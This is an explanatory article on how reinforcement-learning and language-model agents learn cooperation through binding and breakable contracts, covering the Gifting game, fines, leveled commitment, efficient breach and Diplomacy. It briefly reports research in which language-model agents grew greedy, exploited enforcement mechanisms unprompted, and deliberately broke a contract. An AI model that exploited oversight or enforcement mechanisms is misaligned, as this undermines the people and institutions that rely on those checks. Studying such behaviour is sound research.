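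(The outsider in this experiment shows how little a beaten player has to go on. The third player at first learned to discard. Once the other two were trading, discarding earned it nothing extra, and its moves began to fluctuate at random, because the training method includes a small bonus for varied behaviour. An outsider like this can't be relied on to punish broken deals.)

The control changes two things at once. The bot returns every gift, and it also follows a fixed rule, so the first learner no longer faces a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. An experiment with language models helps to separate these effects. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained new agents, each on its own reward alone, against two different fixed partners in a game about dividing coins. One partner was a large model that was generally cooperative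 and easy to mislead, and the new agent learned to exploit it. The other rewarded cooperation and punished greed, and the new agent learned to cooperate with it. Both partners were fixed, so a predictable partner isn't enough for cooperation unless it also reciprocates.

Neither experiment shows that the agent itself learned to reciprocate. Against a bot that copies everything, an agent does best by giving every time, so it never needs to check whether the bot returned its last gift. Two such agents would cooperate with each other, but a third agent that kept their gifts and discarded its own chips would beat them both.

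### An economy with no trade

Hughes and colleagues suggest reading Gifting as a toy model of an economy. Each player starts with chips, which represent goods that are useless to it but useful to the others. Without trust nobody trades, so the economy's "gross domestic product" is zero. When agents can sign binding contracts, they exchange chips. Hughes and colleagues advise treating this analogy with a lot of caution.

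The analogy is flawed mainly because trade in Gifting creates no value. In a real economy, two people trade because each prefers what the other has, and both can end up better off without anyone else losing. In Gifting the total prize is always 1, so when two players trade and gain 1/6 each, the third loses 1/3. Suppose instead that A gives all its chips to B, B gives all its chips to C, and C gives all its chips to A. Fifteen chips change hands, which is the maximum output, but each player still gets 1/3, the same as if they had all thrown their chips away. The volume of trade therefore doesn't measure how well off the players are as a group. Hughes and colleagues also write that the model shows the benefits of forming corporations of two members, rather than one or three. That follows from the fixed prize, since a group of all three has nobody left to take from, and it makes these corporations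 more like cartels than productive firms.

Gifts do create value in Gift Refinement, one of nine simulated social dilemmas in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), because a token becomes more valuable when one agent gives it to another. Guo and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, either on each agent's own reward or on a reward common to the whole group. Agents with individual rewards received an average of 0.03 tokens as gifts, against 28.37 for agents with the common reward, and the group's return was 105 instead of 505. So independent learners also fail to trade when trade would make the group almost five times as well off. This result supports the economic point much better than Gifting does.

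Guo and colleagues also tried giving each agent a partial stake in the others' rewards. When an agent valued a reward to another agent at a quarter of a reward to itself, the return in Gift Refinement rose only to 184. In Clean Up, where agents must clean a shared river before apples will grow, the same stake raised the return from 0 to 1,260. In all nine games, agents needed some sharing of rewards to achieve a good result. But another method, which trains agents to maximize the group's total reward, produced almost no gifts in Gift Refinement (0.01 tokens), so learning to trade can be hard even when trading would increase the reward agents are trained on.

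### Has newer training fixed the problem?

Hughes and colleagues (2020), who used small networks and short games, describe defection by independent learners in social dilemmas as a pattern with much empirical support. It has not been proved that such learners must end in defection in every social dilemma, and some pairs do cooperate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that two Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on their learning parameters.

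*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent comparison. Its agents played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could see the full history of each game, so they could reward and punish each other. One of the two training methods was advantage actor-critic, which Hughes and colleagues also used. Two agents that learned only from playing each other ended in mutual defection, whereas agents that played half their games against a varied pool of fixed opponents learned to cooperate. This suggests that long games and a memory of past play are not enough on their own for independent learners to discover reciprocity.

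Language models can also become greedy when each is trained on its own rewards, even though they have already learned from many examples of human cooperation. Piche and colleagues tested models from several families in three two-player dilemmas and rewarded each agent for its own results. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B, all the models initially earned more than greedy players would, then drifted towards greed as training went on. Letting agents play against earlier versions of themselves didn't prevent this.

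In the coin-dividing game, the agents could send each other a message before making their proposals. Each coin was worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, but neither knew at first which value was its own. After training, the agents honestly shared the private information that revealed this, but each still proposed to take all the coins. They earned 27.5 each per round, while agents that Piche and colleagues had trained on the sum of both rewards earned 49.9. Honest communication did not help them cooperate, because knowing who valued the coins more gave neither player a reason to let the other have them.

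These experiments involve only two players, so they test the dilemma inside an alliance but not the competition with outsiders. An outsider could make an alliance harder to form, for example by offering one partner a better deal, so the two-player results probably understate the difficulty.

### When there are several ways to cooperate

Unlike players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, potential allies often don't know what cooperation would look like. They may agree that they should work together but disagree about the terms, so agents that have each learned to cooperate can still fail to form an alliance.

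Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem in agents from separate training runs, as when two companies each develop a negotiator and the negotiators first meet once deployed. These agents differ from independent learners because they may take account of the rewards or learning of other agents in the same run, but they have never met agents from other runs. One of the games is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to attend a concert together. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Neither can gain by betraying the other, so there is no greed of the usual kind.

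*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of this work by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports payoffs for agents trained with LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its own policy affects the other's learning. Partners from the same run averaged 2.69 and 1.34, while partners from different runs averaged about half as much, 1.30 and 0.70, because some runs had settled on Bach, others on Stravinsky and others on alternating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from different runs cooperated without trouble.

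The draft also tested agents that cooperate with partners who follow a particular standard of fairness and punish those who don't. When both agents aimed for the highest total payoff, partners from different runs averaged 3.87 and 0.97. When both aimed for a more equal outcome, they got 2 each. When the two agents followed different standards, both got nothing. Both standards are reasonable, and each agent would have earned more if either had adopted the other's standard.

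Stastny and colleagues built agents that accept more than one standard and switch when they detect that a partner is following a different one. These agents cooperated far more often, but a partner that accepts only one standard can always get them to switch to it.

The players in Gifting face a disagreement of this kind, and it is hard to settle by appealing to fairness. Any two of the three can ally, and every player would rather be in the alliance than left out. The players are interchangeable, so the rules don't favour any pair. Even agents that had somehow learned to return gifts would still have to decide whom to give their first chip to. If A chose B, B chose C and C chose A, they would end up with the same three-way draw they get by discarding.

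## How do binding contracts between two agents make alliances possible?

A binding contract lets two agents agree on an exchange before either has given anything, and stops either from backing out. Hughes and colleagues added a channel for such contracts to Gifting, the game in which players give chips to each other or discard them. Agents with the channel learned to form the alliances that independent learners had not formed, although each agent still learned only from its own rewards.

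### The contract channel

At every step of the game, each player submits one offer naming a partner, an action the player wants from that partner, and an action the player promises in return. A player that wants no contract submits an empty offer. Suppose A offers to give B a chip if B gives A one. If B offers the same deal from its side, the offers match and the contract binds. If B's offer differs in any detail, there is no contract and both players act as they like.

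The program that runs the game enforces a binding contract by masking the scores that the agent's network gives to every action except the promised one, so the agent is certain to take that action. In Gifting, only one player moves at a time, so to guarantee both gifts the mask has to last until each partner has had its turn.

At each step, every agent sees the offers that all agents made on the previous step. An unmatched offer binds nobody, but it shows the others what that agent was willing to sign. If A repeats its offer, B can accept it one step late. Each agent submits only one offer per step, so it can sign at most one contract per step, and with three agents at least one is always left without a contract.

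Hughes and colleagues gave their agents the same network as the independent learners, with one addition. The original network ends in a policy head, a final layer that produces the probabilities of the agent's moves. The new network has a second head that produces the probabilities of its offers. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce a single number, the loss:

$$L \;=\; L_{\text{moves}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{offers}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1.80$$

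Both heads learn by advantage actor-critic, the same method that trained the independent learners. The weight α makes errors in the offers count almost twice as much as errors in the moves. Nothing in the loss rewards an agent for signing a contract. The only reward is the prize at the end of the game, so the agents have to find out by playing that contracts help them win it. (A small bonus for varied offers keeps them from settling on one too early.)

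### Why binding removes greed and fear

In the one-chip version of Gifting, with C always discarding, the payoffs T = 1 and S = 0 create the dilemma. Both come from one-sided gifts, which a contract to exchange chips makes impossible.

Suppose A and B can each offer the exchange or offer nothing, and that both discard when they have no contract. A's payoffs are then:

| | B offers the exchange | B offers nothing |
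|---|---|---|
| A offers the exchange | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A offers nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A now loses nothing if its offer goes unanswered, and it can no longer collect B's chip without giving something in return. Greed (T − R) falls from 1/2 to −1/6, and fear (P − S) falls from 1/3 to 0. Choosing what to offer is therefore not a social dilemma, although the underlying game still is.

Contracts also change the learning dynamics. If A offers the exchange with probability x and B with probability y, A's expected payoff is 1/3 + xy/6, and its slope with respect to x is y/6. A always learned to give less without contracts, but now it learns to offer the exchange more often whenever B sometimes offers it too. The slope gets steeper as B offers more often.

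Binding contracts make an alliance safe to enter, but two agents that never offer a contract have no reason to start, because the slope is zero if B never offers. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) found the same limitation in a related scheme for binding plans. Their scheme makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection remains one too.

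Contracts also work when each player has five chips. Without contracts, trade unravelled from the end because neither partner could trust the other to return the last chip. A contract protects every exchange, including the last, so trade doesn't unravel. C could still break the tie between A and B by giving one of them a chip, but C would gain nothing by it.

Contracts can be worth signing even before agents learn to play well. If A and B both pick their moves at random in the one-chip game while C discards, each can expect 7/27 (about 0.26) of the prize. The exchange gives each of them 0.5. An untrained partner can't break the contract either, because the mask leaves it only one move.

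### Finding a contract by chance

How likely are two untrained agents to make the same offer? With n players and k possible actions each, a player can choose among

$$(n-1)\,k^2 + 1$$

offers: any of the n − 1 partners, any action to request, any action to promise, and the empty offer. A player in three-player Gifting has three actions (a gift to either of the others, or a discard), which makes 2 × 9 + 1 = 19 offers.

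If all 19 possible offers are equally likely, A names B with probability 9/19, and B matches A's offer with probability 1/19. A and B therefore agree on some contract in 9/361 of steps, or about 2.5%. Most of these contracts are useless or one-sided. In the one-chip game, only one of the nine, the mutual gift, gives both partners more than a third, and a given pair signs it by chance once in 361 steps on average.

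Random offers match often enough for agents to learn from them. A game has 15 steps and three possible pairs, so random offers would produce at least one mutual gift in about 12% of games, though sometimes too late for both partners to have a chip left. The odds improve as soon as one agent starts to favour the exchange. If A offers it to B at every step, B's random offers match one time in 19. A single match also completes the exchange, whereas independent learners would have to learn both to give and to make their gifts depend on what they had received.

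These odds worsen quickly in larger games.

| Game | Possible offers | Chance that a given pair agrees on any contract | Chance of one particular contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifting with 3 players | 19 | 2.5% | 1 in 361 |
| Gifting with 7 players | 295 | 0.06% | 1 in 87,025 |
| 7 players with 100 actions each | 60,001 | 0.0003% | 1 in 3.6 billion |

In the last of these games, agents that began with random offers would almost never see a useful contract. Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, has far more possible actions, and DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* describes negotiation algorithms designed to handle that many.

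Hughes and colleagues leave contracts between more than two players to future work because the number of possible alliances grows exponentially with the number of players. Three players can form 3 alliances, seven can form 119 and ten can form 1,012.

Part of the difficulty is that both players must name the same contract at the same moment. Zhu and colleagues split the process into stages. Each agent first proposes only its own next action. All agents then see the combined plan and accept or reject it. If they all accept, the plan is binding. Otherwise, each agent acts freely. An agent with three actions therefore has 3 possible proposals instead of 19, although the number of combined plans still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

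Zhu and colleagues tested this on groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents in a public goods game, where everyone benefits from contributions but each agent does best by leaving them to the others. The agreement rate stayed above 99% at every group size. These agents had more help than those in Gifting, because each considered how its proposal would affect whether the others accepted, and an extra term in training favoured proposals that benefited everyone.

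A binding contract between two agents can create an alliance in a constant-sum game because no one else has to consent to it. A plan that needs everyone's consent can't do this. In the three-player game Gifting, for example, a plan that gives two players more than a third of the prize each leaves the third player with less, so that player will reject it.

### Two experiments in Gifting

Hughes and colleagues first trained two agents with the contract channel alongside one without it. The two contractors learned to sign contracts with each other and consistently reached a two-way draw, which left the third agent with nothing. In the earlier experiment with three independent learners, each had received a third of the prize.

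The comparison is good evidence that the channel made the difference, since the game and most of the network were the same. But each contractor has only one possible ally, so it never has to choose whom to trust with the first chip, a choice that three equal players can't easily settle.

In the second experiment, all three agents could sign contracts. Discards fell and the number of contracts rose over training, so the agents had learned to trade. But their rewards became unsteady as they competed to be in the pair that shared the prize.

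Hughes and colleagues also played 50 games after training and recorded how many contracts each player signed and how many chips it collected, which gave 150 data points. Players that signed more gifting contracts collected significantly more chips. Hughes and colleagues take this to demonstrate that contracting is advantageous, but the evidence is weak because the program makes the partner hand over a chip whenever a player signs an exchange. The two numbers would rise together even if contracts did not help players win.

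A player's chip count also doesn't determine its reward, since two chips win the whole prize against rivals with one each, but four win nothing against a rival with five. The 150 points aren't independent either, because every contract counts for two players and all three players in a game compete for the same chips. The first experiment is much more convincing because its agents differed in whether they could sign contracts at all.

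Neither experiment tested offers without enforcement, so exchanging offers might have helped the agents coordinate even if nothing had forced them to keep their word. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, tested agreements with and without enforcement in a different game. Four simulated countries with identical costs decide each year how much effort to put into reducing their emissions. Any country can propose an agreement to another, promising some effort and requesting some in return. The proposal is much like an offer in Gifting, except that the other country accepts or rejects it.

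Without a penalty for breaking agreements, the countries kept free-riding. With moderate climate damage, their total reward was between −89.5 and −88.2 across three training runs, below the −87.1 they would have received from a fixed rule of equal effort. A low penalty raised the total to between −85.9 and −85.1, while a high penalty made the agents avoid ambitious promises. Everyone can gain from an agreement in this game, unlike in a contest over a fixed prize. If unenforced promises do little even here, we should expect them to do less in Gifting, where a player who breaks a promise can win everything.

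### Earlier contracts between programs

Computer scientists used contracts between programs long before anyone trained agents to sign them. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed a way for networked machines to share work. A machine with a task, called the manager, announces it to the others. Each machine ranks the announced tasks it is able to do and bids on those that suit it, and the manager awards the contract to the best bidder. Any machine can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another.

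Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. Some machines have sensors but little processing power, while others can process signals but have no sensors. Each sensor machine bids to work for the nearest manager, and the manager chooses bidders that together cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Smith calls this agreement by mutual selection, and matching offers in Gifting are another form of it. However, the machines in Smith's network all work on the same problem, and none can gain by taking a contract and then failing to deliver, so the protocol can help machines find suitable partners without having to address greed or fear.

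Self-interested players need protection from each other. *Strategic negotiations for extensive-form games* (De Jonge and Zhang, 2020) presents a negotiation algorithm that lets such players make binding commitments about their future moves. It works in any non-zero-sum game whose rules are written in a standard language for describing games. In several experiments, it strongly outperformed players that did not negotiate and came close to the outcomes that theory predicts for ideal negotiators.

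De Jonge and Zhang's algorithm needs the rules of the game because it finds good agreements by searching through possible continuations. The agents in Gifting never receive the rules and learn a contract's value from the games they win and lose. This makes their success more surprising, but also dependent on finding a useful contract by chance early in training.

### Limits of a contract over single actions

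Each contract in Gifting fixes one action for each partner, which suits the game because the partners can exchange equal favours. The same kind of contract would also solve Matching, where two players need only promise to play the opposite of the stubborn player. It would help less in Odd One Out. If the stubborn player always plays 0, two partners can promise to play 0 as well and get a third each. To average a half each, they would have to take turns winning, and whoever lost the first round would need a guarantee of winning the second.

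Longer contracts can guarantee that a favour is returned. Zhu and colleagues tested a two-player game in which one player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. No one-step plan benefits both players, because whoever grants the favour is left worse off. When agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns granting the favour, and both gained overall.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) object more broadly, in *Get It in Writing*, that players sign a contract over actions only if it makes all of them better off under the game's original rewards. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, the best arrangement may be for one agent to clean while the other eats the apples, but no self-interested agent would agree to do all the cleaning. Two agents might still agree to share the cleaning, so Christoffersen and colleagues go too far when they write that no agent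 would consent to a binding contract to clean. The problem is likely to affect alliances between unequal partners when the action that most helps the pair leaves one of them worse off.

They also point out that "clean the river" isn't a single action. An agent has to walk to the river, find the pollution and remove it piece by piece, and the designer would have to program this behaviour by hand before an agent could promise it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that single actions are probably too fine-grained for contracts in larger environments. They suggest that contracts could instead describe a more abstract state of the game, or that allies could let a central agent decide for them.

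### Who enforces the contract?

The main objection to these experiments is that they assume an enforcer. The agents learn which contracts to sign, but they don't learn to keep them, because the program prevents them from breaking a contract. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that binding agreements covering every eventuality "trivialize trust", and they call masking "a heavy-handed and invasive way" to make agents honour their commitments. They leave open how contracts might emerge and persist without externally imposed enforcement.

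As with the copying bot, the agents learned to use an institution that somebody else had built. The same is true of Zhu and colleagues' agents, whose environment also enforces the plans they accept.

Whether it is realistic to assume that contracts are binding depends on the setting. The operator of an online marketplace could enforce contracts between trading programs, and courts enforce ordinary contracts between firms. But competition law in many countries voids agreements between rivals to collude against their customers or other firms, and some of those agreements are the closest real counterparts to an alliance in Gifting.

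Enforcement could also come from the agents themselves. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), agents reward and punish one another and learn from this which behaviour their group approves of. They need no central authority, but they must see every reward and punishment given within the group. Real enforcers can also make mistakes that agents can exploit. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an edge over their competitors, without being trained or prompted to do so.

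## What happens when a contract can be broken at a price?

If agents can break a contract and lose some reward, they have to learn to keep their promises as well as make them. Hughes and colleagues tested this version of Gifting because the law usually leaves people free to act and punishes a breach afterwards. In *Economic Analysis of Contract Law*, Shavell (2003) explains that a court can respond to a breach by making the party either do what it promised or pay money. The mask that forces agents to take a promised action is an extreme version of the first, and a fine is closer to the second.

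### How large must the fine be?

Agents offer and sign contracts as before, but each signatory now has six steps to take the action it promised. If it fails, it loses 1 unit of reward, equal to the whole prize. Agents can sign a new contract once they have kept or broken the old one. Nobody receives the penalty, so after a breach the payoffs no longer add up to 1.

The one-chip version of Gifting shows what size of fine deters a breach. Suppose A and B have signed a contract to exchange chips, C always discards, and a signatory that hasn't given its chip by the end loses an amount F. A's payoffs are:

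| | B gives | B discards |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | 1/2 | 0 |
| A discards | 1 − F | 1/3 − F |

Before paying the fine, A gains T − R = 1/2 by breaking the contract if B gives its chip, and P − S = 1/3 if B discards it. Any fine above 1/2 therefore removes both greed and fear, and A does best to give its chip whatever B does. A fine between 1/3 and 1/2 would remove only the fear.

The threshold is the same when each player has five chips. Withholding one gift can at most turn a two-way tie into an outright win, or a defeat into a two-way tie, and either change is worth 1/2. The fine in the experiment was therefore twice as large as it needed to be.

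### Why agents first learn not to sign

A large fine deters agents that can plan, but untrained agents break contracts by accident because they choose their moves at random. If every player's turn counts as a step, six steps give each of the three players two turns. An agent that picks one of three actions at random fails to take the promised action on either turn with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. Its expected fine is therefore 0.44, which is more than the average player wins, a third of the prize.

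Agents can avoid the fine by keeping their contracts or by never signing any, and it is much easier to learn never to sign. Suppose that everyone discards except when carrying out a contract, so that a single exchange of chips decides the game. If each partner fails to perform with probability f, the contract is worth

$$V \;=\; \frac{(1-f)^2}{2} \;-\; \frac{2f^2}{3}$$

to each of them. The first term covers the case where both perform and the second the case where both fail. When only one performs, both end up with nothing, because the fine wipes out the other's prize. With f = 4/9, V is about 0.02, against 1/3 for an agent that doesn't sign. Signing pays only if f is below about 16%, which requires each partner to take the promised action on about 60% of its turns.

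If A offers the contract with probability x and B with probability y, the slope of A's expected payoff with respect to x is y(V − 1/3). While the agents are unreliable, V is below 1/3 and the slope is negative, so both learn to stop offering. When they later become reliable enough for V to exceed 1/3, y is close to zero, and so is the slope. Hughes and colleagues describe the result as overfitting, since the agents have learned never to offer a contract by the time they can act sensibly. Masked contracts, which nobody can break, didn't cause this problem.

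### The trembling hand

Hughes and colleagues solved this by making agents sign contracts during training. They call the method a "trembling hand", game theorists' term for players who occasionally make a move they did not intend. At each step, the program looks for two agents that are not already in a contract, picks a contract between them at random, and makes each of them suggest it with probability at least 0.5.

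If the two agents' choices are independent, they sign the chosen contract at least a quarter of the time. If all nine contracts open to a pair are also equally likely, the pair that the program picks signs a mutual gift at least once in 36 steps on average, compared with once in 361 for a given pair that makes random offers. The agents also keep signing contracts when they would otherwise have stopped. As they improve at the game, they learn that they can fulfil a contract and avoid the fine, which makes signing worthwhile.

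The researchers also ran games without the trembling hand, which they did not use to train the agents. The reported results come from these games, so the agents freely offered the contracts in them.

### Contracts to discard, then contracts to give

In the one experiment with fines, all three agents could sign contracts. At first they learned to discard their chips, and signed contracts in which both partners promised to do so. Every game ended in a three-way draw. Later they found that contracts to exchange gifts were more useful, and began to compete for places in two-player alliances, where each partner won half the prize and the outsider got nothing.

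It makes sense that contracts to discard came first, since an agent that already discards on nearly every turn can sign one with almost no risk of a fine. The contract may also have protected the agent during training. The program forced new contracts only on agents without one, so an agent already under contract to discard could not be forced to promise a gift it had not yet learned to make.

The agents gave fewer gifts than they had under binding contracts. Hughes and colleagues think this is probably because the agents sometimes broke their contracts, so some of the fear and greed that lead to discarding remained. This is plausible, but greed alone can't explain why agents broke contracts when the fine was twice what they could gain. Accidents are a better explanation, because the training bonus for varied moves was nearly three times as large as in the experiment with binding contracts.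 An agent that varies its moves more will sometimes miss a promised action, which gives its partner reason to be wary of signing.

The length of contracts may also have reduced gifting. A contract that takes the full six steps occupies both partners for 40% of a 15-step game, leaving less time for other contracts. Hughes and colleagues don't specify what happens if a game ends before a contract's deadline. If the fine lapses, agents can break contracts signed near the end without penalty, and gifting could unravel from the last chip backwards, as it does without contracts. The learning rate also differed between the two experiments, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the mask with a fine.

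Hughes and colleagues tried only one size of fine, while Moll-Elsborg and colleagues tried three in a game where four countries promise each other to reduce emissions. With a low penalty, the countries broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. A medium penalty ended the breaches and left total rewards about the same. A high penalty also ended them but discouraged ambitious promises, and at least one country had no accepted proposals. The worst total reward, −88.5, was about as bad as when breaking an agreement carried no penalty.

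Countries in this game can make no effort, half effort or full effort. A country that chooses at random breaks a promise of half effort a third of the time and a promise of full effort two thirds of the time. A high penalty therefore makes ambitious promises especially risky early in training, when agents are still imprecise, which may be why these agents learned to avoid them.

### When leaving is useful

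Hughes and colleagues treat every breach as a failure, but earlier work treats breaking a contract as a useful option. *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposed that automated negotiators should be able to leave a contract by paying the other party an agreed penalty. The size of the penalty sets the level of commitment, from none when the penalty is zero to effectively binding when it is very large.

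A contract that can be broken at a price is meant to let agents respond to changes, such as a machine breaking down or a better offer arriving. A contract could instead list what each party must do in every eventuality, but *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) points out that such lists can become enormous, and that a party may lie about an event that only it can observe. With a penalty for leaving, each agent can decide for itself when circumstances have changed enough. Shavell makes the related argument that a party that must pay damages for breach will perform in roughly the circumstances that a detailed contract would have specified.

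Sandholm and Lesser give an example in which two parties would agree to a breakable contract but not to a binding one. A customer needs a job done that a supplier can do, and each expects an offer from somebody else before the work begins. The customer's outside price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the supplier's outside income anywhere from 0 to 110. On average, the customer would pay 50 elsewhere and the supplier would earn 55, so no price in a binding contract suits them both.

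Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5 and let the customer leave by paying the supplier 22.5. (Sandholm and Lesser show that any penalty between 2.5 and about 30 works at this price if only the customer can leave.) The customer leaves if it finds an outside price below 30, because 30 + 22.5 = 52.5. This happens 30% of the time, and the outside price then averages 15. The customer's expected cost is

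$$0.3 \times (15 + 22.5) + 0.7 \times 52.5 = 48$$

and the supplier's expected income is

$$0.3 \times (55 + 22.5) + 0.7 \times 52.5 = 60$$

| | Customer's expected cost | Supplier's expected income |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 55 |
| Binding contract at 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Customer can leave for 22.5 | 48 | 60 |

Both do better with the breakable contract because it keeps them together only when that is likely to be worthwhile. When the customer stays, it would have paid an average of 65 elsewhere, which is 10 more than the supplier could expect to earn elsewhere. When the customer leaves, staying would have cost the pair an average of 40. A binding contract would gain the pair 10 in 70% of cases and lose them 40 in the other 30%, for an average loss of 5. The breakable contract keeps the gain, worth 7 on average, and avoids the loss.

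The supplier accepts this contract partly because it receives the penalty. If the 22.5 disappeared, like the fine in Gifting, the supplier could expect only 53.25 and would do better to wait for its outside offer.

Agents can also be too reluctant to leave. Suppose the price is still 52.5, but the customer can leave for 30 and the supplier for 20, and the supplier must decide first. An outside offer above 72.5 would cover the supplier's penalty. But there is a 22.5% chance that the customer will leave anyway, which would free the supplier and pay it 30. The supplier therefore waits unless its outside offer exceeds about 87. Sandholm and Lesser show that both parties can still expect to gain from the contract, even though they sometimes stay in it when leaving would be better for the pair.

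These results assume that agents reason perfectly about each other and know how likely different outside offers are. Simulations in *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* included agents that don't look ahead. In every setting tested, the best penalties were low but greater than zero, so breakable contracts outperformed both binding contracts and no commitment.

### Efficient breach

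Legal scholars have a similar idea, the theory of efficient breach. Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, traces it to a 1970 article by Robert Birmingham and credits its influence to Richard Posner's 1972 textbook on law and economics. The simple version of the theory recommends that whoever breaks a contract pay the other party the profit that party would have made from it. A party will then break the contract only if it gains more than the other party loses.

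In Klass's example, a seller can make an item for $8 and has agreed to sell it for $10 to a buyer who expects a $2 profit. Another customer then offers $13. If the seller breaks the contract, it earns $5, pays the buyer $2 and keeps $3, more than the $2 it would make by performing. If the other customer offers only $11, the seller would keep just $1 by breaking the contract, so it prefers to perform. A penalty of $4 would stop the seller from accepting even the $13 offer, although the new customer can use the item to create more value.

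Klass reports that few economically minded scholars still defend the simple theory. One moral objection is that a promise to perform isn't a promise to perform or pay, and that the law shouldn't encourage people to break their word. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, warned that courts often can't measure the value of a contract accurately and that the theory ignores the costs of bargaining and resolving disputes.

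Gifting has no efficient breach, meaning one that makes the two partners better off in total. If B takes A's chip and discards its own, B gains 1/2 and A loses 1/2. Damages equal to A's loss would leave B indifferent between keeping and breaking the contract. Because there is no efficient breach to deter, a heavy fine does no harm once agents can reliably keep their contracts. Gifting is therefore a poor guide to how large penalties should be in real markets, where costs and offers change after firms have signed.

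Charging too little for breaking a contract is also a problem. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model supplier that kept delivering until its remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately broke the contract. It lost those payments but did not have to compensate the customer, so it had no incentive to weigh the customer's loss against its own saving.

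### What does forced signing concede?

The trembling hand weakens the claim that agents discover contracts by themselves, because it means the program had to interfere with their offers during training. With fines, the agents did control their own moves after signing. In the experiment with binding contracts, the program controlled those moves, but the agents found useful contracts without being made to sign any.

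The program picked contracts at random, without favouring mutual gifts, so the agents still had to learn which contracts were valuable and how to keep them. They continued to sign after the researchers removed the trembling hand. The experiment shows that agents can learn to use and maintain a system of breakable contracts once they have enough experience of it, but not that they would start using one unaided.

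Other researchers have also had to help agents find good agreements. Zhu and colleagues added their extra training term, which favours proposals that benefit everyone, because self-interested agents may explore too inefficiently to find the better equilibria. The term gives agents more guidance about what to sign than the trembling hand does, but they can still reject every plan. Christoffersen and colleagues also expose agents to randomly chosen contracts during training, though their contracts transfer rewards.

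Forced signing may not be necessary in every game with fines. The countries in Moll-Elsborg and colleagues' game learned to make agreements without a trembling hand. They could start by promising no effort, which even an untrained agent can deliver, and promise more as they became reliable. Players in Gifting can't build up gradually in this way, because they either promise a chip or don't. Training agents with masked contracts first and introducing fines later might make the transition more gradual, though Hughes and colleagues did not test this.

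## Do contracts still work in a game as large as Diplomacy?

Agents in Gifting could find useful contracts by chance because each player had only 19 possible offers. In the board game Diplomacy, each player would have more than 10⁴² possible offers through the same channel, so random offers would practically never match. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) made contracts work in Diplomacy by having agents use simulation to search for good ones. They then let agents break their contracts and tested whether retaliation by the victims could keep promises credible.

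### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power at the start of the twentieth century. According to *DipLLM* (2025), which presents a language model trained to play the game, the map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player wins by controlling a majority of the supply centres. Each turn, the players talk in private, write orders for all their armies and fleets, and reveal the orders simultaneously.

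Combat involves no luck. As Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) explains, each unit has a strength of 1, each valid support from another unit adds 1, and the stronger side wins. An army attacking an unsupported defender therefore fails alone but succeeds with the support of one other unit, which can belong to another player.

Supporting a neighbour's attack in Diplomacy creates the same difficulty as a gift of chips. The supporting unit can't move that turn, so the helper gives something up and the neighbour gains. Peace is also risky. Neighbours who trust each other can send the units on their shared border to fight someone else, but a player who does this is left open to attack. Only one player can win outright, so allies improve their chances at the expense of the others. Meta, whose researchers also built Diplomacy agents, notes that the game has no binding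 agreements.

A Diplomacy player orders all its units at once, which gives it between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders per turn, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves in chess. Players call communication "press". In full-press games they talk in ordinary language, and in no-press games they can't talk at all. The agents built by Kramár and colleagues play a restricted form in which they can communicate only by proposing and accepting contracts.

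### Contracts as restrictions

Kramár and colleagues define a contract as a pair of sets,

$$D = (R_i, R_j)$$

where $R_i$ contains the actions that player i may still take on the next turn and $R_j$ does the same for player j. A contract could, for example, forbid one player to move its army in the Ruhr to Burgundy and require the other to move its unit in Brest to Gascony, while leaving their remaining units free. If each set contains a single action, the contract fixes both players' moves completely, as in Gifting.

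An agent with a binding contract masks the forbidden actions. If $\pi_i(a)$ is its usual probability of taking action a, its probability under the contract is

$$\pi_i^{R_i}(a) \;=\; \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\sum_{a' \in R_i} \pi_i(a')} \quad \text{for } a \in R_i$$

and zero for every other action.

Kramár and colleagues tested two protocols for reaching agreement. Under Mutual Proposal, each pair of players can make only one contract, a promise of peace for the next turn. Neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. A player at peace with several others must respect the restrictions of every contract.

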